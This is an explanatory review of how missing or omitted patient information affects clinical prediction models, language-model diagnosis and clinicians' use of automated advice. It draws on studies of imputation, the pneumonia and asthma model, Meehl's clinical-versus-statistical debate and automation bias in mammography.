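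The larger error comes from assuming that the patient is typical. Someone on a surgical ward, or with a fresh scar, is more likely than average to have had an operation. If that likelihood is 60%, the risk is 27%, nearly twice the figure on the screen. In a hospital that scans everyone with a risk above 20%, this patient would miss a scan because the system filled in the average.

Better methods use the rest of the record. Multiple imputation fills the gap with several plausible values, based on patients with similar known inputs, and combines the results. It could get close to 27% if the record shows that the patient is on a surgical ward. But if the scar is the only clue, the program cannot use it.

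An attribution chart hides this kind of gap almost perfectly. In a logistic model, as in a linear one, an input's attribution to the total *z* depends on how far the patient's value is from the average. If the program has filled in the average, the attribution for surgery is 1.5 × (0.2 − 0.2), which is exactly zero. It would still be zero if the coefficient were ten times as large. (Attributions in percentage points can differ slightly from zero, again because the curve bends.)

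The doctor therefore sees an empty bar next to surgery, or no mention of it if the chart lists only the most influential inputs. Finding out whether the patient had surgery would change the risk from 15% to either 12% or 38%, but from this chart the doctor would naturally conclude that surgery did not matter for this patient.

Clinicians seem to distrust filled-in averages when they know about them. Stempfle, James and colleagues (2024), in *Handling missing values in clinical machine learning*, surveyed clinicians from 29 French trauma centres about a patient who might be in haemorrhagic shock, a dangerous state caused by blood loss. The clinicians saw three readable models (a points score, a logistic regression and a decision tree), with one of the patient's values missing. When the researchers supplied the average haemoglobin level, almost all of the 23 clinicians who answered said it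 did not affect their decision. One wrote, "I don't see the relevance of giving him an average value."

Many clinicians said they would estimate the missing value themselves from the patient's history and other findings, which is how a doctor might arrive at 60% instead of 20% in the clot example. Some would assume the worst, although one pointed out that this could waste resources. Others would calculate only part of the score or not use it. The clinicians also wanted programs to mark filled-in values clearly and, ideally, show how uncertain they are.

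The survey is weak evidence for a general preference. The researchers invited 214 clinicians, and only 20 of the 55 responses were complete. The answers also conflict. Stempfle and colleagues report a strong preference for clinical estimates over automatic ones, but when participants chose methods for each model, filling in the average was among the most popular choices. The survey did not test whether clinicians' own estimates would have been more accurate than automatic ones. Only six participants correctly interpreted the logistic regression with a value missing, which suggests that many would not have noticed the problem with the 15% above.

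### Treating the absence as a clue

A missing value can itself be evidence about the patient, which is called informative missingness. Groenwold (2020), in *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems*, gives the example of cholesterol in general practice. Many patients have no cholesterol result, probably because their doctor thought their risk of heart disease was too low to justify the test. These patients may therefore be healthier than those who were tested, whatever the result was. Groenwold also cites a study which found that, for many common laboratory tests, the time a doctor requested the test predicted death within three years better than the result did.

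Developers can give the model an extra yes/no input for whether a value is missing. The model then learns that a missing cholesterol result means low risk. This works as long as doctors keep choosing whom to test in the same way. Once they know that cholesterol affects the score, they may test people they would previously have left untested. A missing result then no longer means what it did in the training data.

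Groenwold demonstrated the problem with 20,000 simulated patients. About half lacked a measurement, and lower-risk patients were more likely to lack it. He then applied the trained models to new simulated patients and changed who received the measurement. The table shows the AUC for two kinds of model, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

| Who is measured once the model is in use | Model with an input for missingness | Model with multiple imputation |
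|---|---|---|
| The same kinds of patient as before | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Everyone | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| A random half | 0.54 | 0.66 |

While the simulated doctors' testing habits stayed the same, a model that was told whether a measurement was missing did better than one that had the measurement for every patient, which scored 0.66. The doctors' decision to test reflected something about the patients that the record did not contain. But when a random half of patients received the measurement, the first model did little better than chance. When everyone received it, that model overestimated the risk by about 10 percentage points on average, because the patients with measurements in its training data were the ones doctors were worried about.

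Multiple imputation looks much steadier, but the table probably overstates how steady it would be in practice, because Groenwold used the disease outcome to fill in missing values and a doctor doesn't know the outcome for a new patient. The simulation also uses only one invented dataset, so it shows that such a failure can happen but not how often. Groenwold does not recommend one method for every situation.

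He suggests that the risk depends on how the model is presented to doctors. If software silently flags high-risk patients, doctors may never learn which inputs it uses, and their testing habits may not change. A printed score chart shows them the inputs. Attributions would presumably have the same effect as a score chart, so an explanation meant to help doctors check a model could make the model less accurate.

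A model can also pick up on which data are missing without its developers intending it. In *MIASurviveMTP*, Cobler-Lichter, Delamater and colleagues (2025) used records of 46,069 US trauma patients who had received large blood transfusions to predict who would die within six hours. They hoped the predictions would help surgeons decide whether to continue a transfusion when blood is scarce. They deliberately gave the model no input marking which values were missing and filled gaps with the median across all patients, but height still came out as an important predictor.

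The researchers suspect that staff rarely measure height accurately in the most critical patients, so a standard or filled-in height marks the people closest to death. They do not think height itself affects survival. The model used decision trees, which can single out patients with one particular value, so the attribution of a filled-in value can be far from zero, unlike in the logistic example. A doctor might then read that a patient's height had raised the predicted risk, although nobody had measured it.

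To test how much the model relied on this, the researchers filled the gaps in height, weight and temperature with random plausible values instead. The AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.87 for predictions made on arrival and from 0.94 to 0.93 for predictions made after four hours. Noise from the random values may have caused some of this drop. Weight and body mass index became less important in the new models, but the paper does not report the same for height, so the explanation for height is still a guess.

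Even a modest dependence could cause problems. Cobler-Lichter and colleagues warn that a hospital might start copying height from earlier visits or driving licences. Critical patients would then have ordinary-looking heights, and the model would lose one of its signals without any error message.

### A leukaemia model that met unexpected gaps

Infections are a major cause of death among people with chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, a blood cancer. A Danish model called CLL-TIM predicts whether a newly diagnosed patient will have a serious infection or need treatment within two years. It combines 28 algorithms, uses 84 variables and was designed to handle missing values. Some of the algorithms accept missing values, others replace them with medians, and the model has inputs such as "mutation status unknown".

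Agius, Riis-Jensen and colleagues (2024), in *Deployment and validation of the CLL treatment infection model*, describe what happened when they connected it to the record system of two hospitals. Several of its main inputs were missing far more often than in the research data:

| Input | Missing in the research data | Missing in the hospital system |
|---|---|---|
| Stage of the disease | 0% | 72% |
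| Mutation status of an antibody gene | 21% | 91% |
| Chromosome test | 0% | 99.5% |
| General fitness for daily activities | 0.4% | 100% |

Doctors had usually recorded this information, but in free text that the model could not read. For the research data, people had typed it into structured fields by hand. The gaps therefore came mostly from how the hospital stored its records and revealed almost nothing about the patients. The model also could not have learned what a missing disease stage meant, because its training data always included the stage.

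CLL-TIM still produced a prediction for all 1,099 patients in the test. It also reported its confidence in each prediction, which gave doctors some warning. Only 25% of the predictions had high confidence, compared with 83% among patients whose stage and mutation status were available. The high-confidence predictions scored 0.50, compared with 0.29 for all predictions, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

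The confidence rating did not fully make up for the missing information, though. In the original research test, 72% of the patients whom the model confidently rated as high-risk went on to have an infection or need treatment, compared with 58% in the hospital system. Among the few patients with both stage and mutation status on record, the figure was 94%, but that is based on only 31 confident predictions.

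The standard score for this leukaemia, CLL-IPI, gives a result only when all five of its inputs are available. The researchers could calculate it automatically for just 7 of the 1,099 patients. Agius and colleagues conclude that complex models with many inputs are better suited to new hospitals than simple models. This is fair for fully automatic predictions, but it makes the simple score look worse than it is, because a doctor who can read the notes could often find the missing facts and add up the score by hand. As a workaround, the hospitals have since begun to enter stage and mutation status in structured fields, which would help both models.

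### Language models and incomplete cases

If a case description leaves something out, a language model can ask about it, express doubt or simply give a diagnosis.

In *MedClarify*, Wong, Heesen and colleagues (2026) measured how much different kinds of patient information affect diagnostic accuracy. They took 469 cases from three sets of medical questions and sorted the facts into six categories: symptoms, social history, past illnesses, physical examination, laboratory tests and imaging. They then removed one category at a time and asked Llama-3.3-70B, an openly available model, for a diagnosis. Accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points without the laboratory results, by 16.6 without the imaging, and by about 7 when either the symptoms or the physical examination was removed. The paper gives conflicting figures for the overall loss (10 to 15 points in the introduction and about 29 in the discussion),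 so the results for each category are easier to rely on.

A system should be judged by whether it responds to missing information, not by a fall in accuracy alone, because doctors would also make more mistakes without test results. MedClarify, the system the researchers built, responds by asking questions. It first has the language model list possible diagnoses with a probability for each, and then generates several questions. It asks the one with the largest expected reduction in uncertainty, updates the probabilities after the answer and repeats the process.

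MedClarify measures uncertainty as entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where *p* is the probability of each diagnosis. Suppose a patient with chest pain has a 50% chance of a clot in the lung, a 25% chance of pneumonia and a 25% chance of a heart attack. The entropy is 1.5 bits. If a question settled whether the patient has a clot, half the time the answer would be yes, leaving no uncertainty, and half the time it would be no, leaving two equally likely diagnoses, or 1 bit. An average of 0.5 bits would remain, so the question would remove 1 bit on average. A question that settled only whether the patient has pneumonia would remove about 0.8 bits, so the system would ask about the clot first. MedClarify also adjusts the calculation so that two closely related diseases count as less different than two unrelated ones.

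In one example, MedClarify was told only that a 50-year-old man had had severe pain in his lower chest for an hour. A simpler system that asked questions without this calculation concentrated on his heart and lungs and diagnosed a heart problem. MedClarify asked whether the pain spread to his back, whether he had vomited and whether he had been drinking alcohol, and correctly diagnosed acute pancreatitis.

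When the researchers removed all six categories at once, MedClarify was 26.9 percentage points more accurate than Llama answering without asking anything. It was only 5.7 points more accurate than the simpler system, so most of the benefit came from asking any questions at all. MedClarify needed about nine questions per case and still got more than half the cases wrong. The simulated patients also made the task easier by giving clear answers, whereas real patients are often unsure and cannot report the result of a blood test that has not been done.

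MedClarify asks questions because its developers built it to. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) tested whether ordinary language models react to a gap on their own. The study took 50 conversations from HealthBench, a set of health conversations for testing AI, and deleted the second half of the user's last message. A good answer would point out the gap, express suitable doubt or ask a question. The study looked for cases where the model instead gave a confident, definite answer, as if the message were complete.

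Claude Opus 4.8 failed in 8% of the conversations, Grok 4.3 in 21%, GPT-5.5 in 30% and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 33%. These figures are based on ratings of each model's answers by models from the other three companies. Gemini 3.5 Flash is a smaller, cheaper model than the others, so its result is weak evidence of how Google's best model at the time would have done.

The deletions were crude, and 24 of the 33 shortened messages Afrasyab examined broke off in the middle of a word. Fourteen were still answerable, and seven asked for tasks such as rewriting a text, where medical caution was irrelevant. A message that stops mid-word is also obviously incomplete, whereas a description by a doctor who forgot to mention an operation looks complete, so models may be less likely to respond with a question about it. The study can't settle this, because the messages with clean endings differed from the others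 in too many other ways.

### Who judges the answers?

There is no answer key for whether a reply was cautious enough, so researchers often use language models as judges. Afrasyab first used GPT-5.5 as the only judge. It rated its own answers as failures in 14% of the conversations and ranked second among the models. With judges from the other three companies, GPT-5.5's failure rate was 30% and it ranked third.

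Part of this difference arose because GPT-5.5 judged every model leniently. After adjusting for that, its apparent advantage from judging itself shrank from 16 percentage points to about 11, which could be chance with only 50 conversations. Across all four models, there was some statistical evidence that judges favoured models from their own company.

Human judges were mostly stricter than the AI judges. Two independent clinicians rated 50 of the answers without knowing which model had written them. One found 52% appropriate and the other 70%, while the four AI judges accepted between 66% and 84% of the same answers. The stricter clinician rejected about a quarter of the answers that all four AI judges had accepted.

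However, the clinicians disagreed with each other on 13 of the 50 answers, and the more lenient one was about as strict as the Grok and Gemini judges. The exact failure rate therefore depends on how much caution a doctor expects. A hospital that wants to use such a model would need its own clinicians to read a sample of the answers, because another AI system could rate the model as safer than they would.

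### Removing an answer and removing a fact

Several studies use multiple-choice questions, which are easier to mark. Some remove the correct option but leave the case intact, to test whether the model can reject all the remaining diagnoses. Others remove facts about the patient, so the model must detect that there is too little information to determine the diagnosis. This second test is much closer to the problem of an operation missing from the record.

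Afrasyab ran both tests on 300 questions from a US medical licensing exam. One test replaced the right option with "None of the other answers is correct". The other kept only the final question and the options, and added an option for not having enough information. The table shows how often each model still picked a specific answer, next to its failure rate in the 50 shortened conversations.

| Model | Correct option removed | Patient facts removed | Conversation cut short |
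|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16% | 22% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14% | 18% | 30% |
| Grok 4.3 | 9% | 9% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8% | 13% | 33% |

Opus had the lowest failure rate in conversation but the highest in both multiple-choice tests, while Gemini did well on the multiple-choice tests and worst in conversation. A good multiple-choice result is thus a poor predictor of how a model responds when a doctor types in an incomplete case. In the multiple-choice tests, the models were also told that one option might be that the information was insufficient, a reminder that doctors would not normally include in their questions. In a smaller test with the complete text, all four models answered at least 92% of questions correctly, so a lack of medical knowledge does not explain most of these failures.

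Removing facts can also fail to test how a model handles missing information. On a second set of exam questions, the models still gave a specific answer 86% to 92% of the time after the case description was removed. Those questions were short, and many could be answered without the description, so a specific answer was often reasonable.

*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams and asked for their confidence in each answer. The models were GPT-5, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B. In one experiment, the researchers added increasingly strong warnings that the information might be incomplete. The models' accuracy hardly changed, and GPT-5 stayed between 82% and 84%. GPT-5 was also the only model whose stated confidence was reasonably close to its accuracy, though it was slightly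 too cautious.

The researchers warned models that information was missing, but they had not removed anything from the questions. A model that ignored the warning still had everything it needed, so its unchanged confidence need not be a sign that it does not recognise uncertainty, which is how the researchers interpret it. The experiment shows how models react to being told that information is missing, but it provides little evidence of whether they would notice a real gap.

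In the other experiment, the researchers replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". Models differed widely in how often they chose it. Some confidently chose a wrong option instead, which is a failure. But the case still contained all its facts, so the "insufficient information" option was not strictly true either, and a model that had worked out the right diagnosis had no accurate option to choose. Afrasyab's wording avoids this problem.

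These studies give only limited evidence that newer models handle missing information better. GPT-5's estimates of its own accuracy were better than those of the older GPT-4o. In Wong and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.1 reached 50% accuracy on one set of cases with MedClarify's questions, compared with 46% for Llama-3.3-70B. Neither result shows whether a newer model is more likely to detect a missing fact on its own. Afrasyab's conversation test comes closest to measuring this, but it did not include older versions of the four models, and all four companies have released newer models since.

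## Can clinicians supply what the system was never told?

A program cannot detect an omitted variable, so someone has to know the missing information and realise that the program doesn't use it. Clinicians may be able to do this during a model's development, by recognising a pattern that an omission has distorted, or at the bedside, by correcting the output for one patient.

### The missing treatment in the pneumonia model

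Caruana and colleagues built a pneumonia model that associated asthma with a lower risk of death. Its 46 inputs covered the patient's history, physical examination, laboratory tests and chest X-ray, but not the intensive care that asthmatic patients went on to receive.

Some hypothetical figures show how this can reverse the apparent effect of asthma:

| | Death rate with usual care | Death rate with intensive care | Share who receive intensive care | Death rate in the records |
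|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 20% | 6% | 95% | 6.7% |
| No asthma | 12% | 4% | 10% | 11.2% |

Asthma makes death more likely under either kind of care. But nearly all the asthmatic patients receive intensive care, so fewer of them die overall. A model with no input for treatment can learn only the overall death rates in the last column. It would therefore rate an asthmatic patient as safer to send home, although that patient's risk of death with usual care is 20%.

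Adding an input for intensive care would not be enough to fix this. The researchers wanted to predict risk before a doctor decided whether to admit the patient, when nobody knew what care the patient would receive. Caruana (2017) also notes that people with asthma often seek care sooner, so part of their advantage may arise before they reach the hospital.

The pattern is an error only for some purposes. Caruana (2022) considers the original model a good one for health insurers, who want to know how many patients will die given the care they actually get.

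### What readability revealed

Researchers first found the asthma pattern in the mid-1990s, while comparing several kinds of model for a planned clinical trial. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But the researchers also tested a program that learned if-then rules, and one of its rules was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

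*Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that the researchers asked the project's doctors about the rule at their next meeting. The doctors thought the pattern was probably real and explained where it came from. They supplied the omitted variable from their own knowledge, but only because somebody could show them a rule that looked wrong.

The neural networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern. The researchers knew several ways to correct them for asthma but could not tell what else needed correcting. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received more intensive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy was protective. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression, despite its lower accuracy.

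The readable model that Caruana and colleagues built two decades later avoided most of this trade-off. On records of 14,199 patients, it had an AUC of 0.857, slightly higher than the 0.846 of a random forest, an opaque method. Its curves also showed lower risks for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, a pattern the original researchers had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients also received earlier or more intensive care but had not confirmed it.

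Developers who find the pattern still do not know the correct value. If they delete the asthma term, the model in the example above would give asthmatic patients roughly the average risk of 11%, about half their real risk with usual care. Experts can redraw the curve so that asthma raises the risk, but they have to judge the size of the increase themselves, because the records contain few asthmatic patients who received usual care. If the developers retrain the model without asthma, it could learn part of the same pattern from a related input such as wheezing.

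### What readability would have missed

People noticed the asthma term because it showed asthma lowering the risk of death. Suppose that only 40% of the asthmatic patients in the table had received intensive care. Their death rate in the records would then be 14.4%, compared with 11.2% for the others. A doctor reading the model would see that asthma raises the risk, as expected, and would have no reason to object. But the model would show a difference of about 3 percentage points, when the difference with usual care is 8 points.

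A readable model also has curves only for the facts it takes as inputs. Pregnancy is not among the later model's 46 inputs, so nobody could tell from its curves whether it underestimates the risk for pregnant women. A doctor would have to notice that pregnancy was missing from the list and know why it mattered.

An odd pattern can be hard to interpret even when it is visible. In the pneumonia model, the risk jumps slightly at age 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first jump may reflect changes in activity and health insurance at retirement, and that the second may occur because doctors treat patients over 85 differently. But they caution that such jumps could also come from chance or from unmeasured variables.

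### Meehl's broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave an example of this problem in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). Suppose a formula gives a 90% probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, based on facts such as his age and field of study. If his doctor then mentions that the professor has just broken his leg, anyone sensible would ignore the formula.

The formula has no term for broken legs because they are rare, and its developers may not have studied anyone who had one. The doctor doesn't need such data, because anyone who understands what a broken leg does can work out how it would affect a trip to the cinema. The same reasoning applies to a patient with an unusual disease, or one who has just stopped taking an essential medicine.

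Meehl did not conclude that clinicians should generally overrule formulas. A broken leg is easy to verify, and its effect is nearly certain. Most reasons clinicians have for treating a patient as an exception are harder to verify and less certain in their effect. In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Dawes, Faust and Meehl reviewed studies in which clinicians could see a formula's result and override it. They concluded that clinicians found too many exceptions, so more of their changes were wrong than right.

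It is hard to improve on a good formula by overruling it. If a formula gives the right yes-or-no answer for 80% of patients, a clinician who overrules it at random will spoil four correct answers for every wrong one they correct. To do better than the formula, the clinician must pick out patients for whom it is wrong more than half the time. A broken leg easily meets this standard, but a vague feeling that the patient looks unwell may not. Dawes, Faust and Meehl thought that clinicians might do better if they overruled formulas less often, though nobody had properly tested this.

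### Clinical and statistical prediction compared

Meehl's book also reviewed about 20 studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of formulas, and found that the formulas nearly always did as well or better. The best-known later review, *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* by Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), covered 136 studies of human health and behaviour. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. Depending on the method of analysis, formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and clinicians in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate.

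The review found that clinicians did worse relative to formulas when the available information included an interview, which casts doubt on the idea that clinicians can correct a formula by talking to the patient. They may have given too much weight to impressions that had little to do with the outcome.

However, the review does not show that clinicians' extra information is worthless. In a 1996 paper on the same body of research, Grove and Meehl attributed the few studies in which clinicians did better partly to chance and partly to their having more data than the formula. The review also covered many tasks besides diagnosis. Most of the studies compared a person's overall accuracy with a formula's, and that comparison cannot show whether the person knew something that would have improved the formula.

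### A test for extra information

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, explain how a less accurate expert can still have useful information. Suppose an outcome depends on two facts, and an algorithm uses the first precisely but has no input for the second. A doctor knows both, but only roughly, as "high" or "low". The algorithm may be more accurate overall, but the doctor's opinion contains information about the second fact that no algorithm could extract from the first.

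They developed a statistical test for this and applied it to real decisions by emergency physicians about whether to admit patients with acute bleeding in the digestive tract or send them home. Hospitals often use the Glasgow-Blatchford score to help with this decision. It has nine inputs: two blood tests, blood pressure, pulse, sex, heart failure, liver disease, fainting, and black stools that contain digested blood. It omits anticoagulant use, which can make bleeding much worse and may not be in the patient's record.

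The researchers used records of 3,617 patients from three hospitals between 2014 and 2018. They counted an admission as correct if the patient had a bad outcome, which meant urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, or readmission within 30 days of being sent home. The table compares the physicians' decisions with simple rules based on the score.

| Who is admitted | Share of patients admitted | Correct decisions | Patients with a bad outcome who were admitted | Other patients who were sent home |
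|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians' choice | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

A rule of admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have missed almost as few serious cases as the physicians did, with fewer unnecessary admissions. The last rule would have produced the most correct decisions, but few hospitals would want it because it would have sent home 27% of the patients who went on to have a bad outcome.

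To find out whether the physicians knew something that the score did not include, the researchers did the following:

1. They paired up patients whose nine inputs were identical. The score cannot distinguish between the two patients in such a pair, and neither can any other algorithm that uses only these inputs.
2. For each pair, they tossed a virtual coin to decide whether to swap the physicians' two decisions. If one patient had been admitted and the other sent home, a swap reversed this.
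3. They counted how many decisions were wrong after the swaps, and repeated the whole process 1,000 times.
4. They compared these totals with the number of wrong decisions the physicians had really made. If the physicians had no useful extra information, swapping their decisions should do no harm on average.

A swap matters only if the two patients received different decisions and had different outcomes. Among 1,000 identical pairs, 44 met both conditions. In 42 of them, the physicians had admitted the patient who had a bad outcome and sent the other one home, and in the other two, they had done the reverse. Tossing a coin would get about 22 right, and the chance of getting at least 42 right that way is less than one in ten billion.

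This is very strong evidence that the physicians used information beyond the nine inputs, but it does not show how useful that information was. In 956 of the 1,000 pairs, either the physicians made the same decision for both patients or both patients had the same outcome, so those pairs provided no evidence either way.

The test also doesn't identify the extra information. It may have come from the conversation with the patient, or equally from something in the record that a larger model could use, such as another blood test. The score also groups laboratory results into bands, so two "identical" patients can have slightly different haemoglobin levels. Alur and colleagues report similar results with other definitions of the inputs.

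Another problem is that a physician's decision can influence the outcome. Doctors can only perform an urgent procedure on a patient who is in hospital, so admission may itself make a "bad outcome" more likely, which would make the physicians look more perceptive than they were. The researchers argue that this problem is limited, because a different specialist usually decided on the procedure and they also counted readmissions. It probably cannot explain a result as lopsided as 42 to 2, but it could have inflated the difference.

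Pairing works poorly for X-rays because no two are identical. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, instead form groups of patients within which none of a chosen set of algorithms can predict much about who has the disease. If doctors' opinions still predict it within a group, those opinions can improve on every algorithm in the set. In one X-ray task, nearly 30% of patients were in groups where doctors' opinions did predict the disease, although the doctors were no more accurate than the algorithms on average. The method does not show whether the doctors had additional facts or saw something in the image that the algorithms failed to use.

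### How radiologists combine their information with a prediction

Clinicians who have extra information must also combine it properly with the system's output. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) tested this with 227 professional radiologists. Most worked for companies that read scans remotely for US hospitals, and 33 worked for a hospital group in Vietnam.

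The radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients and estimated the probability of various abnormalities. Each radiologist worked under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with an AI system's predictions added, with the patient's clinical history added, and with both added. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI system used. The researchers judged accuracy against the majority view of five experienced chest radiologists who had seen both the X-ray and the history.

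The AI system was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its AUC was 0.85, and the researchers calculated that perfectly combining its predictions with a radiologist's own reading would raise this to 0.88. When real radiologists saw the AI predictions, their estimates moved 18% closer to the system's but were no more accurate on average.

The clinical history reduced the average gap between the radiologists' estimates and the standard by 4%. The gap was about 22 percentage points, so the improvement was small, less than one point. It is still direct evidence that facts the AI system lacked were useful to radiologists. However, these facts were already written down, so the experiment does not show whether radiologists would have found them.

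The effect of the AI predictions varied widely between cases, which the average result does not show. Accuracy improved when the system was confident that an abnormality was absent, or when the radiologist had been unsure. It fell when the system was uncertain, or when the radiologist had confidently, and usually correctly, ruled the abnormality out.

To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues modelled how radiologists change their minds. The model uses odds, the probability that an abnormality is present divided by the probability that it is absent:

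log(final odds) = d × log(odds from own reading) + b × log(strength of the AI evidence)

The strength of the AI evidence is how much more often the system makes that prediction for patients with the abnormality than for patients without it. If a radiologist combined this evidence perfectly with their own reading, *b* and *d* would both be 1. This holds only if the evidence is limited to what the prediction adds to the radiologist's reading, because both come from the same X-ray.

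In the best-fitting version of the model, *d* was 0.87 and *b* was only 0.26, so the radiologists gave the AI evidence far too little weight, which is the opposite of automation bias. They also treated the AI's prediction as if it were independent of their own reading, so they counted some of the same evidence twice.

Double counting can push an estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose that 10% of patients have an abnormality. A radiologist sees a shadow on the X-ray and estimates the probability at 50%, while the AI system's estimate from the same shadow is 30%. Since 30% is well above 10%, the radiologist treats it as further evidence for the abnormality and, giving it a weight of 0.26, raises the estimate from 50% to about 59%. But the radiologist had already taken the shadow into account, and the system's estimate was lower than the radiologist's. Perhaps only 40% of past patients with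 these two readings had the abnormality, in which case the radiologist should have lowered the estimate.

The researchers estimated that the radiologists' updates moved in the wrong direction in about 22% of readings. In these, the AI prediction increased the gap from the standard by about 4 percentage points. In a further 54%, where the radiologists moved in the right direction but could go too far, the gap grew by about 3 points. In the remaining 25%, it shrank by 11 points, which almost exactly cancelled out the increases in the other two groups.

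These estimates are less certain than the main result because they come from the 68 radiologists who read the same X-rays with and without the AI predictions. The AI system also dates from 2019, and radiologists might treat a newer one differently. But the double counting does not depend on the system's quality. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point with a theoretical model in which part of the effect of AI advice depends on how much it adds to what the person already knows.

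### Moving part of the way regardless

A clinician who knows a decisive fact that the system lacks should depart far from its output, and one who knows nothing extra should usually stay close to it. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) found that people tend to take a weighted average of their own prediction and the algorithm's, using about the same weight whether or not they have valuable information that the algorithm lacks.

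Suppose a program with no input for surgery estimates a 15% risk of a blood clot for each of two patients, and the doctor estimates 45% for each. The first patient has just had an operation, and 45% is about right. The doctor's estimate for the second is based only on a general impression, and 15% is about right. A doctor who always averages the two estimates would put both patients at 30%, which is too low for the first and too high for the second.

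The participants in these experiments worked online, predicting demand for 20 products with the help of an algorithm, and were not clinicians. In the first experiment, their habit of using a constant weight increased prediction errors by 20% to 61%. In the second, the researchers showed people which facts the algorithm used, though not how it used them, and errors fell by 25%. In the third, they encouraged people to stop averaging and to depart from the algorithm only because of information it did not have, which reduced errors by 34%.

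*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proposes a related approach in which people say how much to adjust the algorithm's prediction for facts it does not use, instead of giving their own prediction. The doctor would say how much to add for the surgery for the patient with the operation, and could answer "nothing" for the other patient. The paper proves, for simplified models, that random errors in human judgement do less damage this way.

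Agarwal and colleagues' radiologists may have had the same habit. When they received the clinical history, the average distance between their estimates and the AI system's did not change significantly. But this is weak evidence, because the history could have moved some estimates closer to the system's and others further away.

The radiology experiment is also a reason to doubt that a list of inputs would help clinicians as much as it helped the people predicting demand. The researchers had told the radiologists that the AI system used only the X-ray, and the radiologists had passed a comprehension test before they began, but they still counted evidence from the X-ray twice. A doctor can see from a list of inputs that a program did not use information about an operation. The list is less useful for an impression such as "this patient looks frail", which may partly reflect the age and laboratory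 results that the program has already used.

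## How often do clinicians follow a wrong automated diagnosis?

The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study gave an AI system's predictions too little weight, but in other experiments doctors have given up correct answers because a program suggested wrong ones. The rates in these other experiments range from about 7% to about 80%, largely because the researchers counted different things.

### Mammography before modern AI

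Radiologists in the United States once read many mammograms with computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious spots on the image. Filippo Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, writes in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that after hospitals widely adopted CAD, studies of hundreds of thousands of women did not find the expected benefit.

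How people used the software may be part of the reason. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) summarises the main studies as background to its own tests of AI agents. In 2004, Alberdi and colleagues found that wrong output from computer-aided detection (CAD) led readers to miss cancers they could find without it. In 2013, Povyakalo and colleagues found that CAD raised sensitivity, the share of cancers found, by 1.6 percentage points among the least discriminating readers but lowered it by 14.5 points among the six most discriminating. The best readers probably lost the most because, without CAD, they were finding cancers that the software did not mark.

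Fenton and colleagues (2007) measured accuracy in ordinary screening and found an AUC of 0.871 with CAD and 0.919 without it, a large difference for a screening programme. But clinics that use CAD may differ from others in many ways, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the difference came from readers trusting the software.

Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt reviewed clinical decision support more widely. They measured automation bias by counting "negative consultations", in which a clinician changes a right answer after wrong advice. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, give that review's range as 6% to 11%. They also cite a meta-analysis in which wrong advice made a wrong clinical judgement 26% more likely. At that rate, doctors who would get 20 cases in 100 wrong alone would get about 25 wrong after wrong advice.

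### Mammography with planted errors

The best-known recent experiment found a much larger effect. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, the standard code for how suspicious a mammogram looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each one. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong, which is the high error rate Sánchez warns about.

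| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The first column shows how the radiologists did with correct suggestions, which probably helped them, so the gap between the figures doesn't measure the harm from wrong advice alone. The radiologists had no round of unaided reading, so nobody can say how many of the 12 mammograms they would have got right by themselves. A wrong category also doesn't always lead to a wrong decision, since women in both BI-RADS 1 (nothing to report) and BI-RADS 2 (a harmless finding) return to routine screening. Even so, a gap of 60 percentage points is hard to explain without a good deal of misplaced trust.

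A smaller study came closer to measuring how often radiologists abandon a correct answer. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that Pesapane and colleagues had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms with a real AI system. The researchers secretly moved 30% of its recommendations by one category, so that the errors looked plausible. When the radiologists saw the AI's recommendation first, they followed the wrong recommendation in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%). When they gave their own answer first, they changed a correct answer towards the wrong recommendation in 61 of 180 (33.9%).

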